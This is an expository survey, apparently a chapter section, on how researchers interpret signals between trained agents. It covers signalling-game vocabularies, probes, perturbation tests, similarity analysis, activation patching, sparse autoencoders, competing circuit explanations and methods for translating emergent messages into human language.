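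### Success without a shared vocabulary

Two agents can also succeed while using the same signal in opposite ways. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) trained agents on a game with two situations and two acts, in which each agent sometimes sends and sometimes receives. The agents don't know which act is right in which situation, and the sender never sees what the receiver does. They share only the signal and the reward, which is 1 for success and −1 for failure. Each agent records which signals succeeded in each situation when it was sending, and separately records which acts succeeded after each signal when it was receiving.

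The researchers compare the agents' interpretations by checking what the sender would have done if it had received its own signal. If the receiver does the same, they count the sender's intent as met. If the receiver does something else and still succeeds, they call the exchange a successful misunderstanding.

After 10,000 exchanges, pairs of agents earned an average reward of 1.00, but the receiver met the sender's intent only 49 per cent of the time. That 49 per cent is an average over 1,000 runs. In about 40 per cent of them, the receiver almost always did what the sender would have done, and in another 40 per cent it almost never did. The following pair shows how the second case works when a is right in A and b is right in B.

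| | Sends in A | Sends in B | Act after x | Act after y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | x | y | b | a |
| Agent 2 | y | x | a | b |

When agent 1 sends x in situation A, agent 2 correctly does a. When agent 2 sends x in situation B, agent 1 correctly does b. Agent 1 would therefore do b if it received its own x, even though it sends x when a is correct. The agents are in effect playing two separate signalling games, one in each direction, and nothing makes them settle on the same code in both. If chance decides each code, half the pairs should end up mismatched, which is close to what happened.

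"Misunderstanding" is arguably too strong a word for this, because each agent responds correctly to everything the other sends, like two people who speak different languages but understand each other's. The agents also have no intentions beyond their two records. The measure shows whether they share a vocabulary, not whether a signal informs its receiver.

A shared vocabulary becomes important when a third agent joins. Without one, the newcomer gets x from agent 1 in situation A and from agent 2 in situation B, and its response can't depend on who sent it. After another 10,000 exchanges, the average reward was only 0.80, which corresponds to success in 90 per cent of exchanges. Populations that had begun with a shared vocabulary recovered, so the failures came mainly from the others. The learning rule may have made these failures worse, because by then the agents had stopped exploring at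 random and had thousands of past successes in their records.

When three agents all interacted from the start, the sender's intent was met 98 per cent of the time. Each agent has a single response to x, so its two partners must send x in the same situation. This holds for every receiver, so all three must use the same code. The figure fell back to 50 per cent when two of the three never interacted, a condition in which the third agent's signals can follow a separate code.

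Testing agents with unfamiliar partners can reveal differences that aren't visible when a pair succeeds together. *Drawing with Strangers* (2026) pairs networks from separately trained groups that communicate by sketching, and links their mutual intelligibility to population size.

### Tables of symbols and picture categories

When networks signal about photographs, researchers use human labels to build a modern version of the denotation matrix, because there is no ready-made list of situations to count. In *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021) trained a sender and a receiver on 1.3 million photographs from 1,000 categories. The sender used one of 2,048 symbols for each photograph, and the receiver had to pick the right photograph out of 128.

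Dessì and colleagues then compared the sender's symbols with the labels of about 50,000 new photographs. They counted every symbol, whether or not the receiver succeeded. This avoids the bias in MacLennan's matrix, but the counts describe only the sender. With 2,048 symbols and 1,000 labels, the table has about 40 cells per photograph. Counts this sparse can produce high mutual information by chance, so the researchers checked each score with a permutation test, which shuffles the data to see what chance alone would give. They also divided the mutual information by the average entropy of symbols and labels to put it on a scale from 0 to 1.

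The researchers trained four versions of the pair. The two agents saw either the same picture or versions of it with different cropping, colour and blur, and they either shared a visual network or had one each.

| Pictures | Visual networks | Success with photographs | Success with random noise | Symbol–label score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Separate | 91.2% | 43.4% | 0.50 |
| Same | Shared | 92.8% | 84.7% | not above chance |
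| Altered | Separate | 81.5% | 0.8% | 0.58 |
| Altered | Shared | 82.2% | 0.8% | 0.56 |

The most successful pair's symbols had no detectable link to the categories. The pair could also use them to pick out one image of random noise from 128, which suggests that the symbols referred to low-level features such as the brightness of particular pixels. Ben Zion and colleagues' proof allows this kind of code. Altering the pictures made pixel-level strategies less reliable, and success with noise fell to chance (0.8 per cent).

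Dessì and colleagues also looked at which photographs shared a symbol in the version with altered pictures and separate networks. One symbol went with birds on branches, another with dogs indoors and another with objects that glow in the dark. None of these groups is a category in the data set, so the score of 0.58 partly reflects a mismatch between the agents' categories and the human ones. A low score shows only that the symbols don't follow the labels tested. The receiver may rely on a different property from the one labelled, even when a high score shows that the labels help to predict the symbols.

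Later methods extend the table to signals made of several symbols. *Concept-Best-Matching* (2024) matches symbols to properties, weighting each pair by how often the symbol appears in messages about that property. *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (2025) looks for the smallest sequences that correspond to particular properties. It explicitly defines meaning statistically, because it works from a record of messages without access to the agents.

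A signal can match more than one candidate meaning about equally well. *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (2026) compares the signals in a steering task with several candidates. For each one, it measures how much more accurately the value can be guessed from the signal than by always guessing the most common value. The improvement was 17.6 percentage points for the sector containing the goal and 16.7 points for the direction in which the vehicle had to steer, with overlapping confidence intervals. These results therefore give no good reason to prefer "the goal is over there" to "steer this way". One could take trials with the goal in the same sector and measure how well the signal still predicts the steering direction, then do the reverse. That might show which property the sender's signal follows more closely, but finding out which one the receiver uses would still require changing the signal.

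## Looking inside trained networks

Swapping one signal for another can show that a receiver depends on the signal, but not how the sender's or receiver's network processes the information. Researchers can look for the steps involved because they have access to every weight and activation of a trained network. Grim and colleagues ran their networks on every possible input, but most trained networks are too large for that, so researchers use several methods, each suited to a narrower question.

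### What a probe can decode

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the situation from a network's activations. Suppose we want to know whether a sender encodes the colour of its target. We show it many targets, record one layer's activations each time, and train the probe to predict the colour from those activations while the sender's weights stay fixed. If the probe can predict the colours of new targets, the layer contains information about colour.

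The sender may still never use that information. For example, a sender might have two hidden units, one that is +1 for squares and −1 for circles, and another that is +1 for red and −1 for blue. If the signal depends on the first unit with weight 3 and the second with weight 0, a probe of the hidden units will predict colour perfectly, although the sender signals only shape. A powerful probe can even predict properties that the network hasn't computed. If a layer only copied the pixels of a photograph, a large enough probe could learn to recognise dogs from that copy.

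When information becomes decodable from an agent's memory can help show where it came from. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) proposes a test in which each agent sees its own private state only on the first step. A probe then predicts both agents' states from one agent's memory. The agent's own state should be decodable throughout, but its partner's state should be decodable only after messages arrive. If the probe can predict the partner's state earlier, it must be using something other than the messages.

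### Small changes and large ones

A saliency map shows which parts of an input would affect the output most if they changed very slightly. If uᵢ is one of the inputs and F is the output, the saliency of that input is the size of the slope:

Sᵢ = |∂F/∂uᵢ|.

A perturbation test makes a larger change, such as replacing the whole signal, as Lowe and colleagues' CIC does. The usual measure of how far the receiver's probabilities shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

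D = Σₐ P(a) ln [P(a) / Q(a)],

where P(a) is the probability of act a with the original signal and Q(a) is its probability with the replacement. It is 0 if the replacement changes nothing.

The two methods can give conflicting results. In the one-weight model of training, the receiver reads signal x as +1 and y as −1, and its weight v determines how strongly it responds. The table compares two such receivers when the signal is x and the replacement is y.

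| Weight v | Chance of act a after x | Chance of act a after y | Saliency of the signal | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.0005 | 10.0 |

The second receiver depends almost completely on the signal, yet its saliency is more than 400 times lower because its choice is already so certain that a slight change in the signal makes no difference. Perturbation ranks the two receivers correctly. However, like the CIC with equal weights, it can give a high score because of a signal the sender would never emit in that situation.

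### Signalling while playing Pong

In *Bidirectional Emergent Language in Situated Environments*, Wolff, Mayer and colleagues (2024) applied both methods, along with probes, to pairs of agents that move around and signal to each other. In one game, a version of Pong, two agents must stop two balls from hitting a wall. In the other, Collectors, they must reach targets before time runs out. A single miss costs both agents a point and ends the episode. Neither agent can see its partner, so both may go for the same ball or target. At every step, each agent sends a message of one or more symbols, which the other receives on the next step.

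Agents with a channel did much better than agents trained without one. The average reward rose from about 25 to over 100 in Pong, and from about 10 to as much as 40 in Collectors. During training, the share of steps on which messages had high saliency rose along with the rewards. The pattern was less clear for longer messages. Wolff and colleagues counted a message as important if any part of it had high saliency, so a longer message had more chances to qualify.

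When researchers perturbed the messages of trained agents, they found that the agents' actions depended on the messages at some steps and hardly at all at others. To check this, they replaced messages with noise only at steps where the KL divergence was below 0.02, only at steps where it was above 0.02, or at every step. The table gives the average number of steps before an episode ended.

| Game and message length | No noise | Noise at low-sensitivity steps | Noise at high-sensitivity steps | Noise throughout |
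|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, 1 symbol | 844.0 | 803.1 | 443.9 | 460.4 |
| Collectors, 1 symbol | 231.1 | 256.4 | 47.0 | 47.0 |
| Collectors, 4 symbols | 99.4 | 84.9 | 83.4 | 76.2 |

With one-symbol messages, noise did about as much harm when added only at high-sensitivity steps as when added at every step, and little or no harm when added only at low-sensitivity steps. This is good evidence that these receivers relied on messages only some of the time. Wolff and colleagues conclude that agents send meaningful messages, and act on them, only when they can't succeed without coordinating.

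The four-symbol agents don't fit this conclusion, because noise at low-sensitivity steps shortened their episodes almost as much as noise at high-sensitivity steps. The tests also measured only how the receiver responded to messages. Lowe and colleagues' experiments showed that a message the receiver ignores may still carry information.

To find out what the agents were signalling about, Wolff and colleagues trained classifiers on the high-sensitivity steps. In Pong, the classifiers predicted which agent was higher up. In Collectors, they predicted which target each agent would be heading for five steps later. When given only the two agents' messages, the classifiers were right 68 to 72 per cent of the time in Pong and 66 to 79 per cent in Collectors. When given everything one agent observed, including the message it received, they were right 88 to 93 per cent of the time in Pong and 93 to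 96 per cent in Collectors.

The higher figures are hard to interpret, because an agent's other observations may be enough to infer the answer. For example, an agent close to one ball can expect its partner to be near the other. Wolff and colleagues acknowledge this but think it unlikely to explain the result, because they chose steps at which the agents needed the messages. A classifier trained on the observations without the messages would test this directly.

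The lower figures are also consistent with other translations. The higher agent will often go for the upper ball, so a classifier would probably score about as well whether the message meant "I'm above you" or "I'll take the upper ball".

### Comparing what two agents represent

Researchers can also use representational similarity analysis to test whether sender and receiver organise the same situations in the same way. The method compares relations between items rather than matching hidden units one by one, because two networks can share a code while their units respond differently. The researcher shows both agents the same pictures and calculates, for each agent, how similar its activations are for every pair of pictures. The score is the rank correlation between the two lists of similarities, which is 1 if both agents put the pairs in the same order from most to least alike.

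Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, applied this method to a referential game that Lazaridou and colleagues published the year before. Two agents saw the same two photographs, always of different kinds of object, and the sender used one of 100 symbols to indicate the target. In a second version, the receiver saw different photographs from the sender's, but of the same two kinds of object, which should have discouraged signals about low-level details. In both versions, a separate network, already trained to classify pictures, converted each photograph into 4,096 numbers for the agents. These numbers largely reflect the kind of object shown, and Bouchacourt and Baroni expected successful agents to preserve the similarities between photographs that the numbers capture.

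| Game | Outcome | Runs | Sender with receiver | Sender with input | Receiver with input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | Success | 96 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Same photographs | Failure | 4 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Different photographs | Success | 19 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Different photographs | Failure | 81 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

The successful agents' internal representations agreed closely with each other but not with the input. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input but −0.27 in the sender, while the similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

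Photographs of the same kind of object were less alike in the sender than in the input. If the agents had stopped distinguishing between objects of the same kind because the game never required it, the photographs would have become more alike.

Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the photographs with random noise. Agents trained on the same photographs picked the right target 95 per cent of the time, and agents trained on different photographs did so 87 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Agents could do this with a simple rule in which the sender uses x if the first number in the input is larger for the target than for the other picture, and y if it is smaller. The receiver can make the same comparison for any two inputs, whether or not they depict anything. The agents seemed to be comparing inputs, because swapping the target changed the sender's most likely symbol for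 more than 99 per cent of noise pairs.

A symbol that often went with beavers in such a game therefore need not have meant "beaver". Bouchacourt and Baroni concluded that the agents had extracted no information about concepts. They have strong evidence that the agents could succeed without concepts, but weaker evidence that the symbols were unrelated to concepts. Agents trained on the same photographs still succeeded 72 per cent of the time when the receiver saw a different photograph of the same kind of object, so their symbols must have tracked something that such photographs share.

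*Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) points out that most such studies use a fixed network to supply the visual input, so they can relate signals to that input but not to how agents learn to see. Dessì and colleagues later trained the visual networks too, and found that when they altered the pictures, the agents no longer succeeded when given noise.

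A similarity score can mislead in two ways. The failed pairs that saw different photographs scored 0.74, so a fairly high score doesn't show that agents communicate. The score can also change when behaviour doesn't. If two pictures produce the activations (1, 1) and (1, −1), their cosine similarity is 0. Multiplying the first unit's activation by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's behaviour unchanged but raises the similarity to 0.98.

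### Removing and transplanting activations

Ablation tests whether a network depends on an activation by setting it to zero or to its average. Patching shows more precisely what the activation contributes. The researcher runs a receiver on signal x and records its activations, then runs it on signal y but replaces one activation with its recorded value from x. If the receiver now acts as it would after x, that activation appears to encode the difference between the signals.

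This inference can fail when patching creates a combination of activations that never occurs otherwise. For example, a receiver might have two units that are both +1 after x and both −1 after y. Unit 2 alone determines the act in normal use. Unit 1 feeds only into a third unit, which becomes active when the values of the first two differ and then forces act b. Those values never differ in normal use, so unit 1 has no effect. But if we send x and patch unit 1 with its value from y, the third unit becomes active and the act changes from a to b, which makes unit 1 seem to carry the signal.

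Zhang and Emu try to limit this risk when they replace whole messages between language models. They prefer replacements that a model has produced to random noise, and they measure how closely each replacement resembles ordinary messages. Results from *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (2025) suggest why this matters. In its signalling games, replacing the receiver's activations with another model's worked better than adding the two together. The paper's proposed explanation is that the sum is about twice the usual size and so probably falls outside the receiver's normal range.

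Patching can also test a specific translation. In *What You Can't See Is What You Learn*, Marincat (2026) trained teams of four language-model "cells" to do arithmetic in sequence. The first cell read a starting number, and each later cell could apply an operation described in words. Each cell passed on a message of two 896-number vectors. The numbers ran from 0 to 16 and wrapped around at 17, so starting with 5, multiplying by 3 gave 15, and then adding 4 gave 2. Each cell could read only its own part of the problem in half the teams and the whole problem in the other half.

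If a message stands for the running value, a message for 15 from one problem should work in any other problem where the value is 15. In the six restricted teams that Marincat tested, swapping in such messages preserved behaviour 94 to 100 per cent of the time. Swapping in messages for a different value shifted the answers as predicted. In the example, replacing 15 with 7 before the final step should change the answer from 2 to 11.

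Only one of the ten unrestricted teams did well on new three-step problems, getting 84 per cent correct. It also depended on its messages, but messages for the same running value were not interchangeable between problems. So good performance and dependence on messages do not show that a message stands for the running value alone.

The evidence for the six restricted teams has some limits. Marincat chose them after seeing the results and tested them on problems they had solved. Early training also applied an extra classifier to the messages, which may have encouraged a regular code.

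### Circuits and sparse features

Mechanistic interpretability attempts to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside networks. Much of this work looks for circuits, which are subsets of units and connections that produce a behaviour, and for features, which are properties that the network represents. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder. It turns an activation vector u into a much longer list z in which almost every number is zero, and then reconstructs u from it:

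z = TopK(W₁u), û = W₂z.

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts W₁ and W₂ to bring the reconstruction û close to u. Researchers then try to interpret each position in z as a feature.

Very few of these studies examine communicating agents. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 studies of sparse autoencoders in language processing, whereas only a couple of studies appear to have analysed a channel between models. There seems to be no published circuit-level analysis of agents trained on a signalling game.

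Wu and Zhu (2026), in *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents*, studied a system that lets two different models exchange vectors instead of text. They trained an autoencoder with 4,096 possible features on the messages, and only 50 ever became active. Keeping just four features per position made the messages 128 times smaller, while average accuracy on seven tests fell only from 49.85 to 49.77 per cent.

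Wu and Zhu warn against treating the 50 features as the models' vocabulary. The small number could result from a problem in training the autoencoder, or from the simple structure of the messages, which concentrate their information in 18 of 1,026 positions. When Wu and Zhu removed features at one position, they measured the effect on the reconstructed message but not on the receiver. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) makes the more general criticism that researchers can't verify that an autoencoder has found a network's true features without knowing those features in advance.

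A feature may also need two descriptions, one of what activates it and one of how the output changes when researchers alter it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, examined both for features inside single language models. The two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7 per cent of the features that they could interpret reliably in both ways. If features in messages between agents are similar, labelling one by what activates it in the sender could misdescribe what it does to the receiver.

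### Many explanations for one small network

Even complete access to a tiny network doesn't guarantee a single account of how it works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, so they could test every possible circuit.

They searched for explanations in two ways. First, they looked for circuits that still compute XOR when the rest of the network is removed, and interpreted each unit as a logic gate such as AND or OR. They found 85 circuits with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. Second, they started with an algorithm and looked for groups of units that match its intermediate steps under patching. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

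One unit can have two interpretations. Suppose its activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. If we count anything above 0.3 as "on", the unit computes OR. If we count anything above 0.7 as "on", it computes AND. Either interpretation can be part of a consistent explanation if the interpretations of the other units fit. XOR can also be built from simpler gates in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

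The problem grew with the size of the network. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

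All these explanations agree on which output follows each input. If a sender used such a network to choose its signal, researchers could state exactly when it sends x but might still disagree about whether it computes OR or AND in an intermediate step.

Méloux and colleagues consider whether this matters. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it predicts what the network does and helps people control it. Those who want a single explanation need stricter criteria. Choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one. A stricter rule would require an explanation to show that the parts it leaves out make no difference. This rule supports a fair objection to the 85 circuits, since a circuit that works after the researchers delete everything else may not be what produces the output in the whole network. The objection is weaker against the 159 matches, which the researchers tested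 by patching.

### When the mapping solves the task

The algorithm-first method needs an alignment map, which translates between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables. Researchers usually allow only linear maps, in which each translated value is a weighted sum of activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without such a restriction, a map can perfectly match almost any algorithm to any network that solves the same task.

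The proof relies mainly on the assumptions that each input produces a distinct pattern of activations in every layer and that every layer has some pattern that leads to each possible output. A powerful enough map can then identify the input from its pattern, compute what the algorithm would do, and supply a pattern that makes the network give that answer. This produces a perfect match between the network and the algorithm, but the map is performing the algorithm's computation.

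Sutter and colleagues tested this on language models that had to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The algorithm they tried to find uses one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. They trained non-linear maps and measured how often patching changed the model's answer as the algorithm predicted. This score reached 100 per cent for models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. For a model with 410 million parameters, the most powerful map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000.

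One reply is to restrict the maps, for example to linear ones. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their score roughly followed the model's ability. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't formally justify preferring linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes small recurrent networks that store sequences of symbols in a clearly non-linear way, though it reports no known example of a non-linear causal variable in a pretrained large language model.

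Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some of them link causally unrelated features so that the result resembles the variable researchers are looking for. In one case, the subject's gender appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Stricter maps, which can only rotate the activations, failed to find meaningful representations in tasks that needed more flexibility.

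Another reply is to require that a map work on new cases. Sutter and colleagues found that a map scored low on sentences with names that were not in its training data, which suggests that it had partly memorised the names. This test is promising because it doesn't assume that networks store information in any particular form. But the result depends on how different the new cases are, since the maps did work on new sentences with familiar names. Sutter and colleagues compare the problem to the earlier debate over how powerful a probe should be, which they say researchers never resolved.

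*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that exact agreement between an algorithm and a network under corresponding interventions doesn't show where in the network each variable is. Studying communication between agents can avoid this difficulty. Marincat replaced the whole message between two cells, so he didn't have to search for the combination of activations that carried the running value. Activity inside a cell isn't divided into messages, so researchers have to decide which part to replace.

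## Translating signals into human language

Translating a signal means searching for the human phrase that fits it best, whereas probes and patching test whether a network encodes a property the researcher has already named. The resulting phrase is easy to read, but it can be fluent and still wrong, and English may have no short phrase for what the signal tracks.

### Matching beliefs

*Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) studies agents that send each other vectors of 64 numbers. Machine translation usually learns from sentences paired with their translations, but no such pairs exist for these vectors. The paper proposes that a signal and a phrase mean the same thing if they would give a receiver the same belief about the sender's situation.

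They also considered choosing translations that lead the receiver to act the same way, and used an example with three shapes to show the drawback. One language has a word for each shape. The other has only "few", for a shape with few sides, and "many", for the hexagon and one other shape. The receiver must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" according to the shape's size. The hexagon and the few-sided shape are large, but the third shape is small, so only "few" guarantees that the receiver pulls the right lever for the hexagon. A translation chosen only to match acts would therefore render "hexagon" as "few", which gives the receiver a false belief about the shape.

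To compare beliefs, let s be the sender's situation, m a signal and o whatever else the receiver observes. Bayes' rule gives the belief that a rational receiver would form:

P(s | m, o) = P(m | s) P(s, o) / Σ P(m | s′) P(s′, o),

where the sum runs over all possible situations s′. The same rule gives P(s | w, o), the belief after a human phrase w. The mismatch between signal and phrase is

q(m, w) = average over o of Σₛ P(s | m, o) ln [P(s | m, o) / P(s | w, o)].

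The sum is again the KL divergence, now between two beliefs about the situation. The average gives more weight to contexts where both the signal and the phrase are likely. The best translation is the phrase with the lowest q.

Suppose the target is equally likely to be colour A, a greenish blue, or colour B, a plain blue. The table shows how often an agent sends signal m for each target, and how often people use each of two words for it.

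| | Use for A | Use for B | Belief in A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal m | 45% | 5% | 0.90 |
| "teal" | 9% | 1% | 0.90 |
| "blue" | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |

The mismatch is 0 for "teal" and 0.23 for "blue", so "teal" is the better translation even though people rarely say it. Matching by co-occurrence would choose "blue" because it is common, although a receiver who hears it learns little about which target the sender saw. When the agent sends m, the target is A nine times in ten, and people describing the same targets would say "blue" 58 per cent of the time and "teal" 8 per cent.

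Andreas and colleagues prove a more general version of this point. In the driving game they studied, some people might report their absolute position and others their position relative to something else. If the groups use different words and one group's strategy matches the agent's exactly, belief matching picks only that group's words, however rare they are.

The formula has two limits as an account of what a signal means. It calculates the receiver's belief from the sender's rule, without checking how the actual receiver responds. In the mismatched pair from Lewis's game, it would translate x as "situation A" although the receiver always responds with the act for B. It also returns the closest phrase on the list even when no phrase is close. If the list contained "blue" but not "teal", the translation of m might be "blue", and a reader who saw only the dictionary wouldn't know that the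 match was poor.

### What a good match guarantees

A translator that matches beliefs also limits how much reward the receiver can lose by using the translation. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the mismatch between beliefs is at most D, a receiver that chooses the best action given its belief loses at most √(2D) on average.

The proof relies on the fact that when two beliefs are close, every act has nearly the same expected reward under both. The difference is at most √(D/2) on average. The receiver can overrate the act it chooses and underrate the best act by that much each, and the two errors add up to √(2D).

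With D = 0.02, the loss is at most 0.2, but when D reaches 0.5 the limit is 1, which guarantees nothing. Translating "hexagon" as "many" gives D = ln 2, about 0.69, if the two shapes that "many" covers are equally likely. This is above 0.5, so the receiver's trouble with the levers doesn't contradict the proof. The actual loss can also be much smaller than the limit. In the colour example, a receiver would choose A after either "teal" or "blue", so the worse translation causes no loss. The proof covers only simple games with one signal and one act.

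### Colours, birds and cars

Andreas and colleagues tested their method on three tasks. In two, the sender had to indicate one of two colours or one of two bird photographs. In the third, two drivers who couldn't see each other's cars had to reach their goals without colliding. The researchers recorded nearly 400 driving games between people, who could send each other messages of one to three words.

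To check the translations, Andreas and colleagues used data from people to train a simple model to guess the sender's situation from a phrase. The table shows how often this "model human" picked the right situation from two, which is their measure of whether a translation preserves belief.

| Task | Random phrase | Co-occurrence | Belief matching | Phrase from a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 50% | 72% | 86% | 83% |
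| Birds | 50% | 57% | 75% | 77% |
| Driving | 50% | 45% | 57% | 77% |

For colours and birds, the translations were about as informative as people's own phrases. The driving result was much weaker, only 7 points above guessing. Translations made little difference to whether the cars arrived. When the researchers replayed a person's moves and translated that person's messages for an agent, the completion rate was 67 per cent with belief matching and 64 per cent with random translations. Pairs of agents that shared a code reached only 71 per cent, so this test could not show much difference between a good translation and a bad one.

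The model human agreed with real people 83 per cent of the time on colours and 77 per cent on the other tasks, so it is a reasonable but imperfect substitute. In *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces*, Tucker, Li and colleagues (2021) asked real people to identify a target picture from an agent's unlabelled signal. People did better when the agents had learned signals as points in a continuous space than when every signal was equally distant from every other. This method tests more directly whether people can use a signal, though it doesn't produce a translation.

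### Translation without paired examples

Belief matching needs records of people and agents in the same kind of situation. Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, used only agents' messages and a separate set of English captions, with no record of which message went with which caption.

Their translator began as a language model trained on English. The researchers trained it further on the messages, then on two tasks. In the first, it repaired damaged messages and English sentences. In the second, it translated a message into draft English and learned to recover the message from the draft, then did the same starting from English. This can work if the messages and the English sentences have a similar structure, for example because both often mention the same objects together. Here the English sentences were captions for the same collection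 of photographs that the agents saw, which probably helped.

The agents played a referential game with ten candidate photographs and sent messages of six symbols, each chosen from 64. Levy and colleagues varied how closely the wrong candidates resembled the target. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap in word sequences with a human-written caption, and with CLIP, a network that measures how well a text fits a picture.

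| Wrong candidates | Agents' success | BLEU | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any pictures | 80.2% | 6.85 | 0.183 |
| Each from a different category | 78.4% | 9.21 | 0.191 |
| Same broad group, such as animals | 77.4% | 6.08 | 0.176 |
| Same category, such as giraffes | 70.5% | 7.41 | 0.180 |
| Messages from untrained agents | 13.6% | 0.07 | 0.151 |

BLEU runs from 0 to 100, and each translation was scored on its best match among five captions. The scores are low, but the same system scored only 5.65 when translating Chinese captions, for which it had less data. Real captions scored 0.29 on the CLIP scale, so even the best translations covered only about 30 per cent of the distance from the untrained agents' score to that of real captions.

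Levy and colleagues found that the translations usually captured the main objects or theme of a picture but missed fine detail. Some also added things that weren't in the picture, such as "and a mouse" at the end of one caption. The researchers suggest that the translator had learned how long a caption usually is and filled the remaining space. A reader couldn't tell from the wording which parts of such a caption came from the message.

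The comparison with untrained agents shows that the messages contained information the translator could use. A harder test would score a fluent translation of one picture's message against another picture's captions. Typical captions share many words, so this would show how much of the BLEU score came from the particular message and how much from wording common to most captions.

A caption is also an odd standard for some of these games. When all ten candidates contain a giraffe, the word "giraffe" doesn't help the receiver pick the target. Levy and colleagues suspect these agents used features such as angle, background or size. The translation "a giraffe standing in a field" could score well because the caption mentions a giraffe, even though the translation leaves out whatever distinguished the target.

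*Lost in Machine Translation* (2019) offers a better standard for this purpose, favouring translations that let a reader pick out the original sentence from a set of alternatives. Levy and colleagues propose, as future work, a related test in which the system translates a message into English and back, and the receiver judges how well the result preserves the original. If the receiver still chose the right picture, the English version would have kept what the receiver needed, though a human reader might misunderstand it.

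### Translating a vector into a rule

*Neural Babel*, a small UniReps project, tried to translate vectors of 12 numbers into short rules such as "red and circle". The sender saw five objects and which of them fit a rule. The receiver then had to decide from the sender's vector whether each object fit the rule. The pair was right 99.56 per cent of the time on new examples.

The translator was in effect a probe with words as its output, trained on vectors paired with the rules that had produced the selections. It reproduced the whole rule 38.17 per cent of the time. Some of its other outputs were also correct, because different rules can select the same objects. The sender never saw the rule, so its vector couldn't show which one the program had used. This is a small case of a problem that the philosopher W. V. Quine raised about translation between human languages.

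Counting every rule that selected the right objects as correct raised the score only to 43.24 per cent. A larger problem was that 39 per cent of the answers weren't valid rules, because the translator chose each of the three words independently. Of the valid answers, 70.81 per cent selected the right objects, though they may have come from easier cases. A translator built from a language model would probably have turned the malformed answers into readable ones, making its failures harder to notice.

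The vectors also didn't correspond neatly to rules. After subtracting the average vector, the project found a cosine similarity of only 0.25 between vectors for the same rule, compared with −0.07 for different rules, and both figures varied widely. The vectors may also have encoded details of the particular objects, which a translation into a general rule would miss.

### Extracting rules and parts

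When signals consist of several symbols, researchers can look for rules that connect particular symbols with particular properties. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont, 2026) presents an algorithm for doing this. It groups the messages by a property of the picture, finds positions that have the same symbol throughout a group, combines positions that vary together, and discards positions that never vary.

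Suppose agents use 5-1-3 for a red circle, 5-1-4 for a red square, 5-2-3 for a blue circle and 5-2-4 for a blue square. Both red messages start with 5-1, and both blue messages start with 5-2. The 5 appears in every message, so the algorithm discards it and keeps the rule that a 1 in the second position goes with red and a 2 with blue.

Vanderplaetse and colleagues applied the algorithm to messages about pairs of shapes. In one set of agents, every message had the form 13-12-XX-10-10-10-10-10-YY-ZZ, so only three of its ten positions varied. When both shapes were filled in but different, those three positions were 10-10-10. The algorithm found no rule for the shapes' relative positions, and the researchers concluded that the messages did not contain this information. That may be right, since the receivers chose correctly only about 24 per cent of the time. But the algorithm requires a symbol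 to be the same throughout a group, so it would miss an informative symbol that appeared in 90 per cent of the messages about one arrangement and 10 per cent of those about another.

The rules also depend on which properties the researchers list. Here they included "both shapes are filled" as a separate property. Without it, the algorithm could not have described 10-10-10 so simply.

In *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language*, Boldt and Mortensen look for parts of any length. Their algorithm calculates the mutual information between the presence of each sequence of symbols and that of each combination of properties. It selects the pair with the highest score, removes that pair wherever it occurs, and repeats the process with what remains. Removing the pair prevents one strong association from producing several false ones. If most circles are red, a symbol for "circle" will also occur often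 with red, but once the algorithm has matched the symbol with "circle", it no longer counts as evidence for "red".

In a game with pictures of shapes, the algorithm matched the symbol 32 with "circle", the sequence 3-6 with "not grey" and the sequence 6-12-6-12 with "green or yellow". Across five emergent codes, the average part was between 1.5 and 3.1 symbols long, so it isn't safe to treat each symbol as a word. Synonyms were also more common in these codes than forms with several meanings.

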